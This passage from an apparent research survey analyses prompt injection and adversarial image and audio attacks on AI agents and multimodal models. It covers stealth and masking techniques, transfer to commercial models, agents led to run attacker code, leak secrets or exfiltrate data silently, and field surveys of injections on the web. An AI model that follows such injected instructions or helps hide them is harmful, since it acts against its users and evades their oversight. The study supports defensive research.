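An agent is a model that can use tools to act, such as browsing websites or editing files. Some agents work for long periods without anyone watching. If nobody views the pages and pictures an agent reads, an attacker gains little by hiding an instruction from people.

Chaikin and Sahib found an example in Fellou, another browser with an AI assistant. Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions but treated visible text on a page as trusted. If the user just asked it to visit the attacker's site, the browser sent the page's text to its model, which could then follow instructions in that text. The user could also have read the instructions, but might not have before the assistant acted.

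*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, connected to Discord, where people other than its owner could message it. An attacker could send a slightly altered image that made the agent overwrite a file of notes about its tools. The new notes could later lead it to run the attacker's code or give away secrets. In broader tests, where the user's request was unrelated to the attacker's task, the method succeeded more than 82% of the time on Qwen3.6-27B and more than 47% on GPT-5.5.

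Other members of a Discord channel might see such an image, so the attacker has some reason to make it look ordinary. But the agent's owner is more likely to notice what the agent does afterwards. A strange reply or an unexplained change to a file could expose the attack even if nobody examined the image.

How long the attacker must go unnoticed depends on what they want. Stealing a calendar may take seconds, and the owner can't undo the theft by discovering it the next day. A hidden administrator account is useful only if it survives until the website goes live and the attacker logs in. If the developers have a 2% chance of finding the account each day, the account has about a 55% chance of lasting 30 days and a 16% chance of lasting 90.

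An agent's output can hide an attack even from a user who reads its replies. SC Media reports that in 2025 the security company Tracebit found a flaw in Gemini CLI. The assistant ran commands that sent out the user's data, and its output gave no sign of them. Tracebit reported the flaw on 27 June, and Google released a fix on 25 July. In a statement, Google emphasised sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach, and said that users without one see a permanent red warning. Tracebit pointed out that Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default.

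Early image attacks were easier to notice in the model's reply. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack, the model stated the attacker's instruction in its first answer. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes images that instead change the style, sentiment or point of view of a model's answers. The answers still fit the picture, so a user who compares the two may find nothing wrong. For example, a biased summary of a chart can describe real features of the chart.

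Agents can also expose an attack by reporting it. Zhao and colleagues placed their pictures on web pages and had agents navigate them. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, compared with 37.33% at baseline, and GPT-4o did so in 30.33%, compared with 12.67%. Actions that served the attacker were much rarer, rising from 2.33% to 4.00% for Gemini and from 1.67% to 3.67% for GPT-4o. With 300 cases per model, these are increases from 7 to 12 cases and from 5 to 11, which chance could explain.

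Gemini more often stated the phrase it found before acting on it, while GPT-4o more often tried the page's controls without fully describing the instruction. A user who read Gemini's report could have stopped the agent. When the agents reported the text, they usually did not act on it, which is the worst outcome for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Claude Code's refusal in the Ghostcommit tests has a similar effect, because it said that taking the secrets was inappropriate. If agents announce what they find, an attacker would prefer an instruction that they either follow silently or ignore.

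## When an attack in sound has to go unheard

A sound from a loudspeaker reaches everyone within earshot, including people who aren't using the assistant, while a picture reaches only people who look at it. An attack in sound may therefore have to deceive bystanders even where nobody would have seen a picture. But if the attacker uploads the recording as a file, it may never be played aloud.

An attacker who has to deceive listeners can make the sound inaudible, make it audible but unintelligible, or make it pass for ordinary speech or music. Papers call all three stealthy, but a sound can be stealthy in one of these ways but not the others.

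### Commands that people could not follow

In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues produced commands that people could not understand but devices still recognised. Their slides describe the result as "noise to humans, but speech to devices". Bystanders can still hear the noise, and *DolphinAttack* (2017) objected that such commands remain conspicuous. Its commands used frequencies too high for people to hear.

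Listeners may come to understand a command that was unintelligible at first. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) withhold the wording of their sample commands because anyone who knows the words immediately hears them in the noise. An assistant that repeats a command aloud before acting might also help bystanders hear the words in the noise.

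Other researchers hid commands in songs. *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020) reviews two such studies, in which almost no listeners noticed speech but a considerable share noticed an abnormal noise.

### Hiding a sound beneath a louder one

A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) uses this effect in place of the norm bound in an attack that aims to make a speech recogniser transcribe a recording as a sentence the attacker chose.

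Their method divides the recording into short overlapping windows and measures how loud each frequency is in each window. It picks out the loud peaks and estimates how far each one masks its neighbours. Combining these estimates with the quietest level people can hear in silence gives a masking threshold for every frequency in every window. The optimiser then minimises

total loss = transcription loss + *α* × average of max(0, perturbation level − masking threshold)

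If the threshold at some frequency is 45 decibels (dB) during a loud vowel, a perturbation at 40 dB adds nothing to the loss, and one at 50 dB adds 5 before averaging. In the pause after the word, the threshold might fall to 10 dB, so the same 40 dB perturbation would add 30. A masking threshold therefore allows large changes under loud sounds and almost none in silence, whereas a norm bound allows the same size of change in every sample of the recording.

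All 1,000 altered recordings produced the chosen sentence when Qin and colleagues fed them in as files. They then gave 80 online workers one of three listening tasks. Listeners who were asked whether a single clip contained background noise said yes for 19% of clean clips, 23% of masked ones and 66% of clips from an earlier attack that limited only the size of the change. Listeners who could compare versions were somewhat better at detecting the masked clips. They picked the clean clip as the more natural one 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They called a masked clip identical to its original 76% of the time, compared with 85% for two copies of the same clip. The masked clips were therefore close to indistinguishable from the originals, and closer still to non-suspicious when heard alone.

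However, the masked recordings never worked in simulated rooms, where echoes change the signal. When Qin and colleagues optimised for many simulated rooms as well as for masking, about half the attacks succeeded, but listeners heard noise in 83% of the clips, compared with 6% of clean ones. The researchers did not test the attack in a real room.

Software can also detect or remove sounds that people cannot hear. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, criticise earlier research for assuming that attacks people can't perceive are also undetectable. *Dompteur* (2021) describes a speech recogniser designed to ignore inaudible sound, which forced attackers to make perturbations that listeners could hear.

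### Jailbreaks and injections since 2025

Newer assistants use large audio-language models, which take sound as input much as a VLM takes pictures. *Con Instruction* (Geng, Tran and colleagues, 2025) attacks one of these models as a malicious user would. *AudioJailbreak* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) considers both a malicious user and an outsider who plays a sound just after an honest user stops speaking. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) hides its attack, WhisperInject, in a recorded question about the weather. In AudioHijack, the attack from *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an outsider tampers with a recording that an honest user later gives to an assistant.

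| Attack | Attacker | Stealth constraint | Listening test | Success on open models | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con Instruction | User | None | None | 61–76% | File |
| AudioJailbreak | User | Hide the harmful request | 30 people | At least 46% | File; also a real room, without disguise |
| AudioJailbreak | Outsider | Hide the instruction | Same test | Nearly 100% | File; also a real room, without disguise |
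| WhisperInject | Outsider, in the example given | No sample may change by more than 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1 | 6 people | 46% and 71% on two benchmarks | File |
| AudioHijack | Outsider | Resemble natural echo | None | 79–96% | File |

AudioJailbreak's success rates for the user and the outsider are not comparable. The user wanted answers to harmful requests, and an attack counted as a success if it worked in at least one of ten tries. The outsider only wanted the model to answer ordinary questions with a fixed, rude refusal, which is much easier to achieve.

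AudioJailbreak hides the attacker's intent rather than the sound. It speeds up the spoken instruction, or replaces it with harmless speech, a sound effect or music that carries a perturbation. Listeners judged whether each recording contained an instruction and, if so, whether it was harmful. They heard no instruction in 90% of the sound effects and music, rated 73% of the harmless speech as harmless, and found 65% of the sped-up recordings unclear. Listeners were not asked whether anything sounded strange. Most of these attacks had no meaningful limit on the perturbation, so a listener could have heard heavy distortion and still correctly answered "no instruction".

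Chen, Song and colleagues also played their attacks through a loudspeaker in a real room and recorded them with a phone. The outsider's sound worked in 66% to 84% of attempts at one metre, depending on the model, and in 22% to 44% at three metres. On one model, it never worked unless the optimisation included simulated echoes, even with no limit on the perturbation. They used none of their disguises in these tests, so the results don't show that an attack can work across a room and also escape notice. They also used no disguises in their test on OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, where the user's attack always failed and the outsider's worked at least once in ten tries for 13% to 34% of prompts.

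WhisperInject's listening test was even easier to pass. The six listeners only had to say whether each recording sounded like "How's the weather today?", and they always said yes, even when the limit on the perturbation rose from 0.2 to 0.5. But people can recognise a sentence through a lot of noise. In *SirenAttack* (2019), listeners recognised the original word in 92% of altered clips, nearly the same as for clean ones, but 38.5% of them found the altered clips a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy.

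The scenario in Dingeto and colleagues also fits the attack poorly. They imagine a viral video that makes nearby devices produce harmful content. A person who hears a device answer a question about the weather with instructions for a crime will notice, however well the attack was hidden in the question. A malicious user would want that answer but doesn't need to disguise the question.

The reason for stealth is more plausible in AudioHijack, where the attacker is an outsider who wants the assistant to pass on a malicious link, search the web or email them someone's calendar. The attack alters the recording with short filters that start as the echo of a real room, and it penalises changes from that echo. Chen, Wang and colleagues call the result imperceptible, but they compared it with a copy of the recording that had natural echo added, not with the untouched original. Someone with the original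 might easily hear the difference. A user who receives only the altered file would probably assume that the speaker was in an echoing room, so the attack may well be non-suspicious, although no one tested this with listeners.

A user may still notice what the assistant does. One model often prompted the user for confirmation before sending the email, which lowered that attack's success rate to 59%.

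### What the quality scores miss

AudioHijack's claim to be imperceptible rests on automatic scores, including the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of the recording / power of the perturbation)

Its speech recordings had an SNR of about 29 dB, so the perturbation had roughly one eight-hundredth of the power of the speech. Like PSNR for images, SNR doesn't reflect where the errors fall. For example, a steady hiss may be inaudible during a shout but obvious in the silence after it.

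Vadillo and Santana tested a related convention from earlier papers, which accepted a perturbation if its loudest point was at least 32 dB below the loudest point of the speech, or about one-fortieth of its amplitude. They altered one-second spoken commands to fool a classifier. For every command, roughly 90% or more of the altered clips met this standard. Eighteen people then heard a clean clip, its altered version and a repeat of one of the two, and said which had been repeated.

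| Loudness of the original clip | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Quiet | 97.2% |
| Medium | 91.7% |
| Loud | 55.6% |

Guessing would give 50%. Each figure comes from only 36 trials, so the true rate for loud clips could be as high as 72%, but the standard clearly fails on quieter clips.

Listeners who rated single clips, without the original for comparison, judged 86.9% of the altered quiet clips to contain an artificial noise, compared with 14.7% of the clean ones. The loudest altered clips sounded at least as natural as clean ones. An attacker who can choose the recording would therefore benefit from using a loud one with few pauses.

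The convention fails partly because it compares only the peaks of the perturbation and the original audio. When Vadillo and Santana compared average levels outside the spoken word, the perturbation was less than 20 dB below the background in about half the clips. A clip on their samples page, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, measures −32 dB by the usual method and −7 dB by the one they propose. WhisperInject would fail even the usual standard, because its perturbation reached about a fifth of the maximum possible amplitude and so was at most 14 dB below the peak of the speech.

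Speech-quality scores reflect hearing more closely, but they don't directly measure whether someone would notice an attack. STOI predicts how intelligible speech is. WhisperInject's STOI score fell from 0.70 to 0.59 as its perturbation limit rose, but listeners still recognised every clip. PESQ predicts how people would rate the quality of speech compared with a reference, and a score of about 4.5 means no audible loss. AudioHijack scored 3.16 against the copy with added echo. That is better than the 2.23 of a conventional perturbation, but it hardly suggests that the difference was inaudible.

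Attackers can also fool the scorers. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) describes perturbations that changed the ratings of a neural network that scores speech quality without a reference recording. As with LPIPS, a good score is weaker evidence if the attacker optimised for it.

Listening tests are therefore hard to replace, and they need a separate question for each kind of stealth. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), 25 people listened to each recording and were asked whether they heard anything abnormal, then whether they heard words, then which of eight phrases was hidden in it. For five of the six recordings, only one or two people chose the right phrase, which is no better than guessing. The paper concludes that the attacks sound like noise and are almost unnoticeable, but only the question about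 abnormal sounds tests whether people noticed them.

### A file, a voicemail and a broadcast

A malicious user who uploads an audio file has nobody to hide the sound from. The file only has to reach the model intact, so Con Instruction can start from random noise. On Qwen-Audio, an open model, Geng and colleagues got harmful answers to 61.4% of requests with the sound alone and up to 76.2% when they added text, compared with 1.2% when they typed the requests.

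A voicemail attack on an assistant that processes messages is third-party injection, and how the message must sound depends on whether the recipient plays it. If they only read the assistant's summary, the message can sound like anything, as long as the summary doesn't expose the attack. If they play it, it has to sound like an ordinary voicemail, though it can have some echo or hiss because people expect poor sound from voicemail. Gilmer and colleagues doubted this scenario partly because the assistant would confirm the command aloud, but an assistant that handles messages on its own may not.

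AudioHijack comes closest to this case. On one small model, it worked at least 63% of the time with recordings of only 7.5 seconds. The attack would also have to survive the phone network, which compresses speech and often removes high frequencies. A provider could also scan messages for attacks. A detector based on the model's attention to the recording caught 93% of AudioHijack's attacks, and 69% after the attacker adapted.

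A broadcast that targets assistants in people's homes has the hardest requirements. The sound has to survive a loudspeaker, the echoes of an unknown room and a distant microphone, and everyone in the room can hear it. Ultrasound is of little use because ordinary broadcasts and televisions don't carry it. But the attacker can choose the programme, and could hide the perturbation under loud music or disguise it as a sound effect. Listeners may tolerate a strange noise in a song, but they will probably notice if their assistant answers it. With a large audience, even a tiny share of suspicious listeners could lead to an investigation, and the investigators would have a recording of the broadcast.

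## Whether hidden perturbations work on models the attacker cannot inspect

Most of the perturbation studies described so far gave the attacker full access to a small open model. The most widely used assistants run on their developers' servers, where an outsider cannot compute gradients. An attacker therefore has to build the perturbation on other models and hope that it transfers to the assistant.

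### Building the attack on a stand-in

Researchers call the stand-in models surrogates. Using several at once should favour changes that exploit something the models have in common.

Some attacks optimise the surrogate's output, making a particular text more likely. Others work on its internal representation of the image, which requires only an image encoder. M-Attack-V2, the perturbation attack by Zhao and colleagues whose visibility the user studies above measured, is of this kind. In simplified form, it looks for a perturbation *δ* that maximises

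average over surrogates of cos(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *f*(*t*)), with no value in *δ* larger than *ε*

Here *x* is the original photograph, *t* is a picture of what the attacker wants the model to describe, and *f* gives the list of numbers an encoder produces for an image. The cosine is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. If several encoders produce similar lists for an altered photograph of a dog and a picture of a train, a commercial model with a similar encoder may describe the altered photograph as a train.

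Making a model produce an exact text is harder. A classifier with 1,000 labels has 1,000 possible outputs, while a language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has about 10¹⁰³ possible outputs of 20 tokens. *Repeat-After-Me* suggests this difference as one reason targeted attacks on VLMs transfer so poorly. The count exaggerates the difficulty, because most of those outputs are gibberish that no model would produce. But errors accumulate over a long answer. Suppose a perturbation gives the target model a 90% chance of producing each token of a 30-token command, provided the earlier tokens were right. The model then produces the whole command only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

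Small differences between the surrogate and the target, such as how they split text into tokens, can prevent a perturbation from producing an exact command, even if they would rarely change a label. The user's question also makes the model more likely to give a different answer.

Attacks that change a description can succeed with many different answers. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, a 2026 paper on transfer attacks, requires only that the answer agree in meaning with the attacker's target. If the target is a train at a station, "a locomotive beside a platform" counts as a success.

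### More than 40 models in 2024

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran the largest early test of transfer in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, using more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they had built themselves. They optimised images to make the models give harmful and useful answers to a wide range of requests, and Claude 3 Opus scored the answers.

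In one study, images optimised against each of 30 models individually jailbroke the model they were built on but had little or no effect on any other, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. Safety training made no difference to transfer. Single images optimised against groups of eight models jailbroke all eight, in about as many steps as it took to jailbreak one, but still failed on every model outside the group.

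The exceptions were nearly identical models. In one test, four models began with identical weights and had overlapping training data. An image built on one raised the share of harmful answers on the other three from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was built on. Images also transferred partially to later versions of the same model, but the effect faded with further training.

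When Schaeffer and colleagues used eight close relatives of a target as surrogates, the attack transferred almost completely. It failed only on a model whose developers had trained the projector separately before training it together with the language model. An outsider is unlikely to have eight close relatives of a commercial model. A company that deploys a lightly modified open model may be more exposed, since the attacker can download the original.

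Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the optimiser may have had too large a search space. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 values, each with 256 possible levels, which allows about 10^1,900,000 images, compared with about 10^104 options for a 20-token text attack. With that many images available, the optimiser can find one that exploits only peculiarities of the surrogates.

This calculation lets every pixel value vary over its full range, so the need for stealth does not explain the failure. A norm bound would not remove much of this freedom. At 8/255, each value has up to 17 options, which leaves about 10^968,000 images. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out transferable image jailbreaks and suggested that better constraints might produce them.

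### Constraints that help an image transfer

UltraBreak, the attack in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, uses constraints of this sort. Starting from random pixels, the optimiser repeatedly shifts, rotates and resizes the image, keeps pixel values within a restricted range, and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. It targets answers with the right meaning rather than one exact wording. The resulting image contains smooth shapes that resemble letters. It can transfer to other models, but it is not a hidden perturbation, because the attack has no original photograph and no norm bound.

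The researchers built one image on Qwen2-VL-7B and tested it on five other open models. The table gives average success rates on those five for three collections of harmful requests.

| Requests | No attack | Qi and colleagues' method | FigStep | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 40.6% | 41.5% | 66.5% | 71.1% |
| AdvBench | 6.0% | 5.6% | Not tested | 52.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 35.1% | 28.2% | Not tested | 58.5% |

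The models already complied with many SafeBench requests, so UltraBreak's 71.1% is an increase of only about 30 points, compared with 46 points on AdvBench. The image accounts for only part of these increases, because the attack also adds a fixed instruction to the typed request. On four of the unseen models, the instruction without the image succeeded 40.8% of the time on SafeBench and 25.5% on AdvBench. Adding the image raised these rates to 71.8% and 57.6%.

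UltraBreak's lead over FigStep, the simple lettering attack, comes entirely from LLaVA-1.6. That model answered 80.3% of the SafeBench requests without any attack, and FigStep lowered this to 47.9%. On the other four models, FigStep averaged 71.2% and UltraBreak 66.7%. UltraBreak has the advantage that one image works for many requests, but FigStep beat it on two of the five models and came within 7 points on two more.

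The constraints helped the image work on unseen models. Removing them raised its success rate on Qwen2-VL-7B from 81.6% to 89.8%, but lowered it on four unseen models from 71.8% to 52.0%. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' suggestion that an image made with too few constraints can end up relying on peculiarities of its surrogate model.

Transfer to commercial models was weaker. The attack raised average success from 20% to 32.3% on GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small and now old. On GPT-5 success rose only from 24% to 26%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 30% to 20%. The paper attributes this mainly to size, since these models are far larger than the surrogate. In its tests on open models, transfer improved with larger surrogates and smaller targets.

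### Changing what a commercial model describes

M-Attack-V2 is instead meant to make a model describe a photograph as though it showed something else. Zhao and colleagues optimised each photograph on four versions of CLIP, without querying the commercial models, and kept changes within 16/255. They tested 100 pairs, each with a photograph and a target, and used GPT-6.1 Sol to judge whether each description matched its target.

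On 100 pairs, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The best earlier attacks in the main comparison reached 44%, 45% and 87%. On 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2's rates on the two GPT models were somewhat lower, at 53% and 52%. Adding two other kinds of surrogate raised its GPT rates on the original 100 pairs to 73% and 75%.

Much of the improvement comes from steadier optimisation. The earlier version, M-Attack, compared one small crop of the photograph with one crop of the target at each step. Successive crops gave almost unrelated directions for changing the pixels they shared, even when they overlapped heavily. M-Attack-V2 averages the directions from several crops, which cancels some of the variation and keeps what the directions have in common.

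The results also depend on how closely a description has to match the target. Zhao and colleagues compared the descriptions with human-written keywords for each target. On GPT-6 Astra, 69% of descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords, the loosest threshold, but only 20% matched all of them. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 99% and 48%. The attack often conveys the general subject without controlling the details.

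Newer models are harder to attack. M-Attack succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-5 with low reasoning effort but only 40% of the time on GPT-6 Astra. More reasoning does not necessarily help. The older reasoning model o3 sometimes detected strange patterns and zoomed in on them but still described what the attacker wanted, and M-Attack-V2 succeeded against it 98% of the time. However, if the model's answer mentions the patterns, it may alert a user who could not see them.

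Processing can remove the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. After ordinary JPEG compression, the attack still succeeded between 68% and 97% of the time. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then restores it, lowered success to 8% or less at its strongest setting. That setting nearly redraws the picture, so a service using it would risk losing details its users need.

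A false description can be harmful without any further instruction, as with the altered photograph of an acne drug.

### Disruption without delivery

An attacker who wants a model to repeat a web address has to do more than change how the model describes a picture. Liu and Lao measured the difference with VisInject, the method from the first section, which converts an obviously artificial image into faint noise. They used seven target phrases, including a web address, a request for a card number and a false claim about an election, and added the noise to seven pictures. Four small open VLMs then answered ordinary questions about the clean and altered pictures, giving 6,615 pairs of answers.

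A text comparison found a substantial difference in 66.4% of the pairs. Content related to the attacker's phrase appeared in only 50 answers, or 0.756%, and the phrase itself in two, or 0.030%. Counting any changed answer as a success would have made the attack look highly effective, even though it almost never delivered the attacker's message.

The attack changed 66.4% of answers on average, with at least 98.6% changed on three of the models and none on BLIP-2. BLIP-2 shrinks the picture and compresses it into 32 tokens, which may remove the noise, but Liu and Lao did not test this explanation.

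The few partial successes tended to involve pictures in which the attacker's content would not look out of place. On a scanned shipping bill, one model invented an account number and bank details instead of asking for a card number. Both exact successes involved the web address and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the example Liu and Lao describe, the model mistook a screenshot of computer code for a web browser.

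VisInject is weak evidence about transfer because it tested only models it had also used as surrogates. The attack mostly failed even on those. Bailey and colleagues forced LLaVA to output an exact sentence 94% of the time at only 4/255 by optimising the final image directly with full access to the model, so the norm bound was not the obstacle. In VisInject, converting the phrase into faint noise probably lost most of it. Liu and Lao tried one altered screenshot on GPT-4o, which noted distortion in the image, read the code correctly and did not produce the address. A single attempt is little evidence of how often the attack would fail.

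### A visible line of text

*Repeat-After-Me* (September 2026) compared hidden and visible attacks on the same tasks. The user asked a question about a scanned document, such as what a field on a form said, and the attacker controlled only the image. The question was unrelated to the attacker's goal.

The attacker had two goals, each tested on 100 tasks. The first was to extract a particular detail from private information about an invented user, which the model had been instructed not to reveal. The second was to make the model call a software tool that the user's request did not require. An attempt at the second goal counted as a success only if the model issued a real call with the exact function name and arguments.

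The table gives the range of success rates on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Attack | What it changes | Private information | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE | Pixels, without a norm bound | 0% | 0% |
| TransferEns | Pixels, without a norm bound | 0% | 0% |
| CoTTA | Pixels within a norm bound, plus a covert trigger | 0–1% | 0–10% |
| LangVPI | Visible written instructions | 0% | 0–18% |
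| *Repeat-After-Me* | One visible line of text | 90–99% | 47–85% |

ARE optimised the image on four CLIP models. TransferEns, designed as a stronger test, used three open VLMs and higher-resolution images, and optimised directly for the exact output. Both attacks failed every time, even though neither had to hide its changes.

CoTTA did slightly better. Its own paper, *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), counts an attack as successful if the output contains, implies or carries out the attacker's command. An answer that only states an intention to use a tool might meet that definition but would fail the exact test in *Repeat-After-Me*.

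The comparison favours the visible text because the attacker could revise it using the target model's replies, with up to about 1,600 queries per task, while the perturbation attacks used no queries during optimisation. Before any revision, the visible text produced the tool call 32% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 6% on GPT-5.5 and 4% on Claude Opus 4.7, so being visible was not enough on those last two models.

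Text that the researchers tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 gives a fairer comparison with transferred perturbations. This text produced the tool call in 20% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro without further tuning. Both rates are well above zero, but the surrogate was itself a leading commercial model. The researchers did not test a perturbation attack with the same query budget.

The user's task affects how well these attacks work. In an earlier study, *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) embedded written instructions in ordinary photographs and reached up to 64% success on GPT-4-turbo under stealth constraints. But their instructions did not have to compete with a separate request from the user, as they would in most real uses of an assistant.

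The disadvantage of text is that a defence can read it too. When the researchers extracted all the text from the image and gave it to the model with warnings that it was untrusted, the visible attack's success rate fell to 21% on GPT-5.5, 6% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had not adapted the attack to this defence, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

### Three goals, three different answers

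The results look contradictory only if we treat every attack as an attempt at the same thing.

| Goal | Evidence for hidden perturbations on commercial models | Evidence for visible means |
|---|---|---|
| Change a description | Strong: 60–98% on six recent models at 16/255 | Not compared in these studies |
| Weaken refusals | Mixed, with few tests that isolate the image | Lettering and composed scenes work on some models |
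| Force an exact action | Weak: at most 10% | 47–85% for tool calls |

A hidden perturbation is a practical way to change how a model describes a picture. The attacker is often an outsider who wants an honest user to believe something false about the picture. Writing the false claim across the picture might also influence the model, but the user would see it.

The evidence on weakening refusals is less settled. UltraBreak, which was not hidden, barely affected GPT-5, but the norm-bounded attack in *Jailbreak Connectivity* beat FigStep on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. We can't tell from that comparison how much the perturbation adds to the request alone, but it is a reason not to dismiss such attacks. A malicious user can try both hidden and visible attacks and has no need to prefer the hidden ones.

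An attacker who cannot inspect the model is currently much more likely to force an exact action with readable text than with a hidden perturbation. The attacker must then hide the text some other way or place it where nobody will look before the model acts. In its OpenClaw tests, *Repeat-After-Me* counted an attack as successful only if the agent made the tool call without posting anything else that might alert people in the channel. The attacker could also delete the messages afterwards. Combining an image with typed text succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-5.5, where typed text alone never worked.

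### What stealth costs the attacker

To measure how much hiding an attack reduces its success, a study has to vary how well the attack is hidden and keep everything else the same. Qi and colleagues did this for jailbreaks in 2023, but on small open models they had full access to. Zhao and colleagues come closest to doing it on commercial models, since they ran M-Attack-V2 at three norm bounds.

| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
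|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |

Halving the bound from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered the attack's success rate by 2 to 25 percentage points, and halving it again to 4/255 lowered it by another 30 to 49. These rates are fairly noisy. In the main comparison, the same attack at 16/255 succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 76% on GPT-6 Luna. But the drop at 4/255 is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

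The best perturbation size for the attacker depends on the model. In the user studies, people flagged 42% of the altered pictures at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. If an attack fails whenever someone flags the picture, and flagging is independent of whether the model is fooled, attacks on GPT-6 Astra would succeed about 39% of the time at 16/255 and 32% at 8/255, so the larger change is better for the attacker. On Grok 4.7, the figures would be 58% and 71%, so the smaller change is better. The participants were looking for perturbations, and less attentive users would make 16/255 more favorable.

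The experiment does not include a version without a bound, so it cannot show the full effect of staying hidden on attack success. For exact actions, ARE and TransferEns failed even without a bound, so a tighter one could not make them worse. UltraBreak compares results with and without constraints, but those constraints help the image transfer and do not hide it, so the comparison does not measure this effect either.

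*Repeat-After-Me* provides a similar test for written text, by changing the background behind the line from solid black to nearly the colour of the page. At the lowest contrast, the attack's success at producing the tool call fell from 47% to 0% on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Very small lettering had a similar effect, with success rates of 7% on Claude Opus 4.7, 5% on GPT-5.5 and 76% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers did not ask people whether they noticed the text. If low contrast does hide the text from people, an attacker could hide it from a Gemini user with little loss of success, but would have to leave it legible for the attack to work on the other two models.

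## What real attackers are seen to do

Researchers chose the attacks in the studies above, so the results show what attackers could do. Evidence of what attackers actually do comes partly from two 2026 surveys, which searched public web pages and GitHub for instructions aimed at AI models. Security companies have also described campaigns they came across, and developers have reported some misuse by their own users.

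### Instructions on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They added pages from two search engines that index internet-connected servers, then checked the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and similar pages. This left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Of these injections, 12,075 came from the 1.2 billion addresses, or about 10 per million addresses.

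Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections in the main sample. People who supply content to a site, such as job advertisements, had placed 17.6%, and users writing comments 1.8%. More than half of all the injections tried to disrupt the model, usually by making it produce rubbish. The most common one, found 3,504 times, asked for random numbers. Another 4,093 tried to stop models from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 tried to expose bots. Only 1,521 promoted something or someone, and 13 tried to steal data. (Some had more than one aim.)

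Most of the people who write these instructions are therefore site owners who want to keep automated readers away, and few resemble an outsider trying to turn an honest user's assistant against that user. The site owners still rarely put the instructions where visitors would see them.

| Where the instruction was | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In a part of the page or server response that browsers never display | 10,779 | 70.1% |
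| In the displayed part, but hidden | 2,703 | 17.6% |
| In the displayed part and visible | 236 | 1.5% |
| Gone, or on a page that would not load, when checked in January 2026 | 1,669 | 10.8% |

The top row provides little evidence about deception because most of it consists of HTTP headers, short notes that a server sends along with a page. Software reads them and people normally don't, so a site owner might use a header to address software without caring whether people could read it.

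The figure in the second row may be too high. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5, a common accessibility standard. Most people can read mid-grey letters (brightness 119 out of 255) on white, which have a contrast of 4.48. The count also includes text outside the visible part of the window, some of which a visitor might reach by scrolling. But many of the injections combined several methods, such as tiny letters in a matching colour under another element, and would be hard to see by any standard.

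Khodayari and colleagues tested whether 100 of the injections work on 13 models. They left each injection on its original page, supplied the page in four formats, and asked the models to summarize it.

| Format of the page | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
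| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models given plain text followed the injection most often, at 8%. Models from closed-source developers followed it in only 5 of 800 runs across all formats. These rates apply to summaries, and an agent with tools might do better or worse.

The differences between formats suggest that hiding text from people can work against an attacker, because the code that makes the text invisible also shows that somebody hid it. A model or filter that receives the code can use it as a warning, which is absent when the same instruction is in plain text. The comparison is imperfect, because the longer formats also overwhelmed some models, which then followed no instructions at all.

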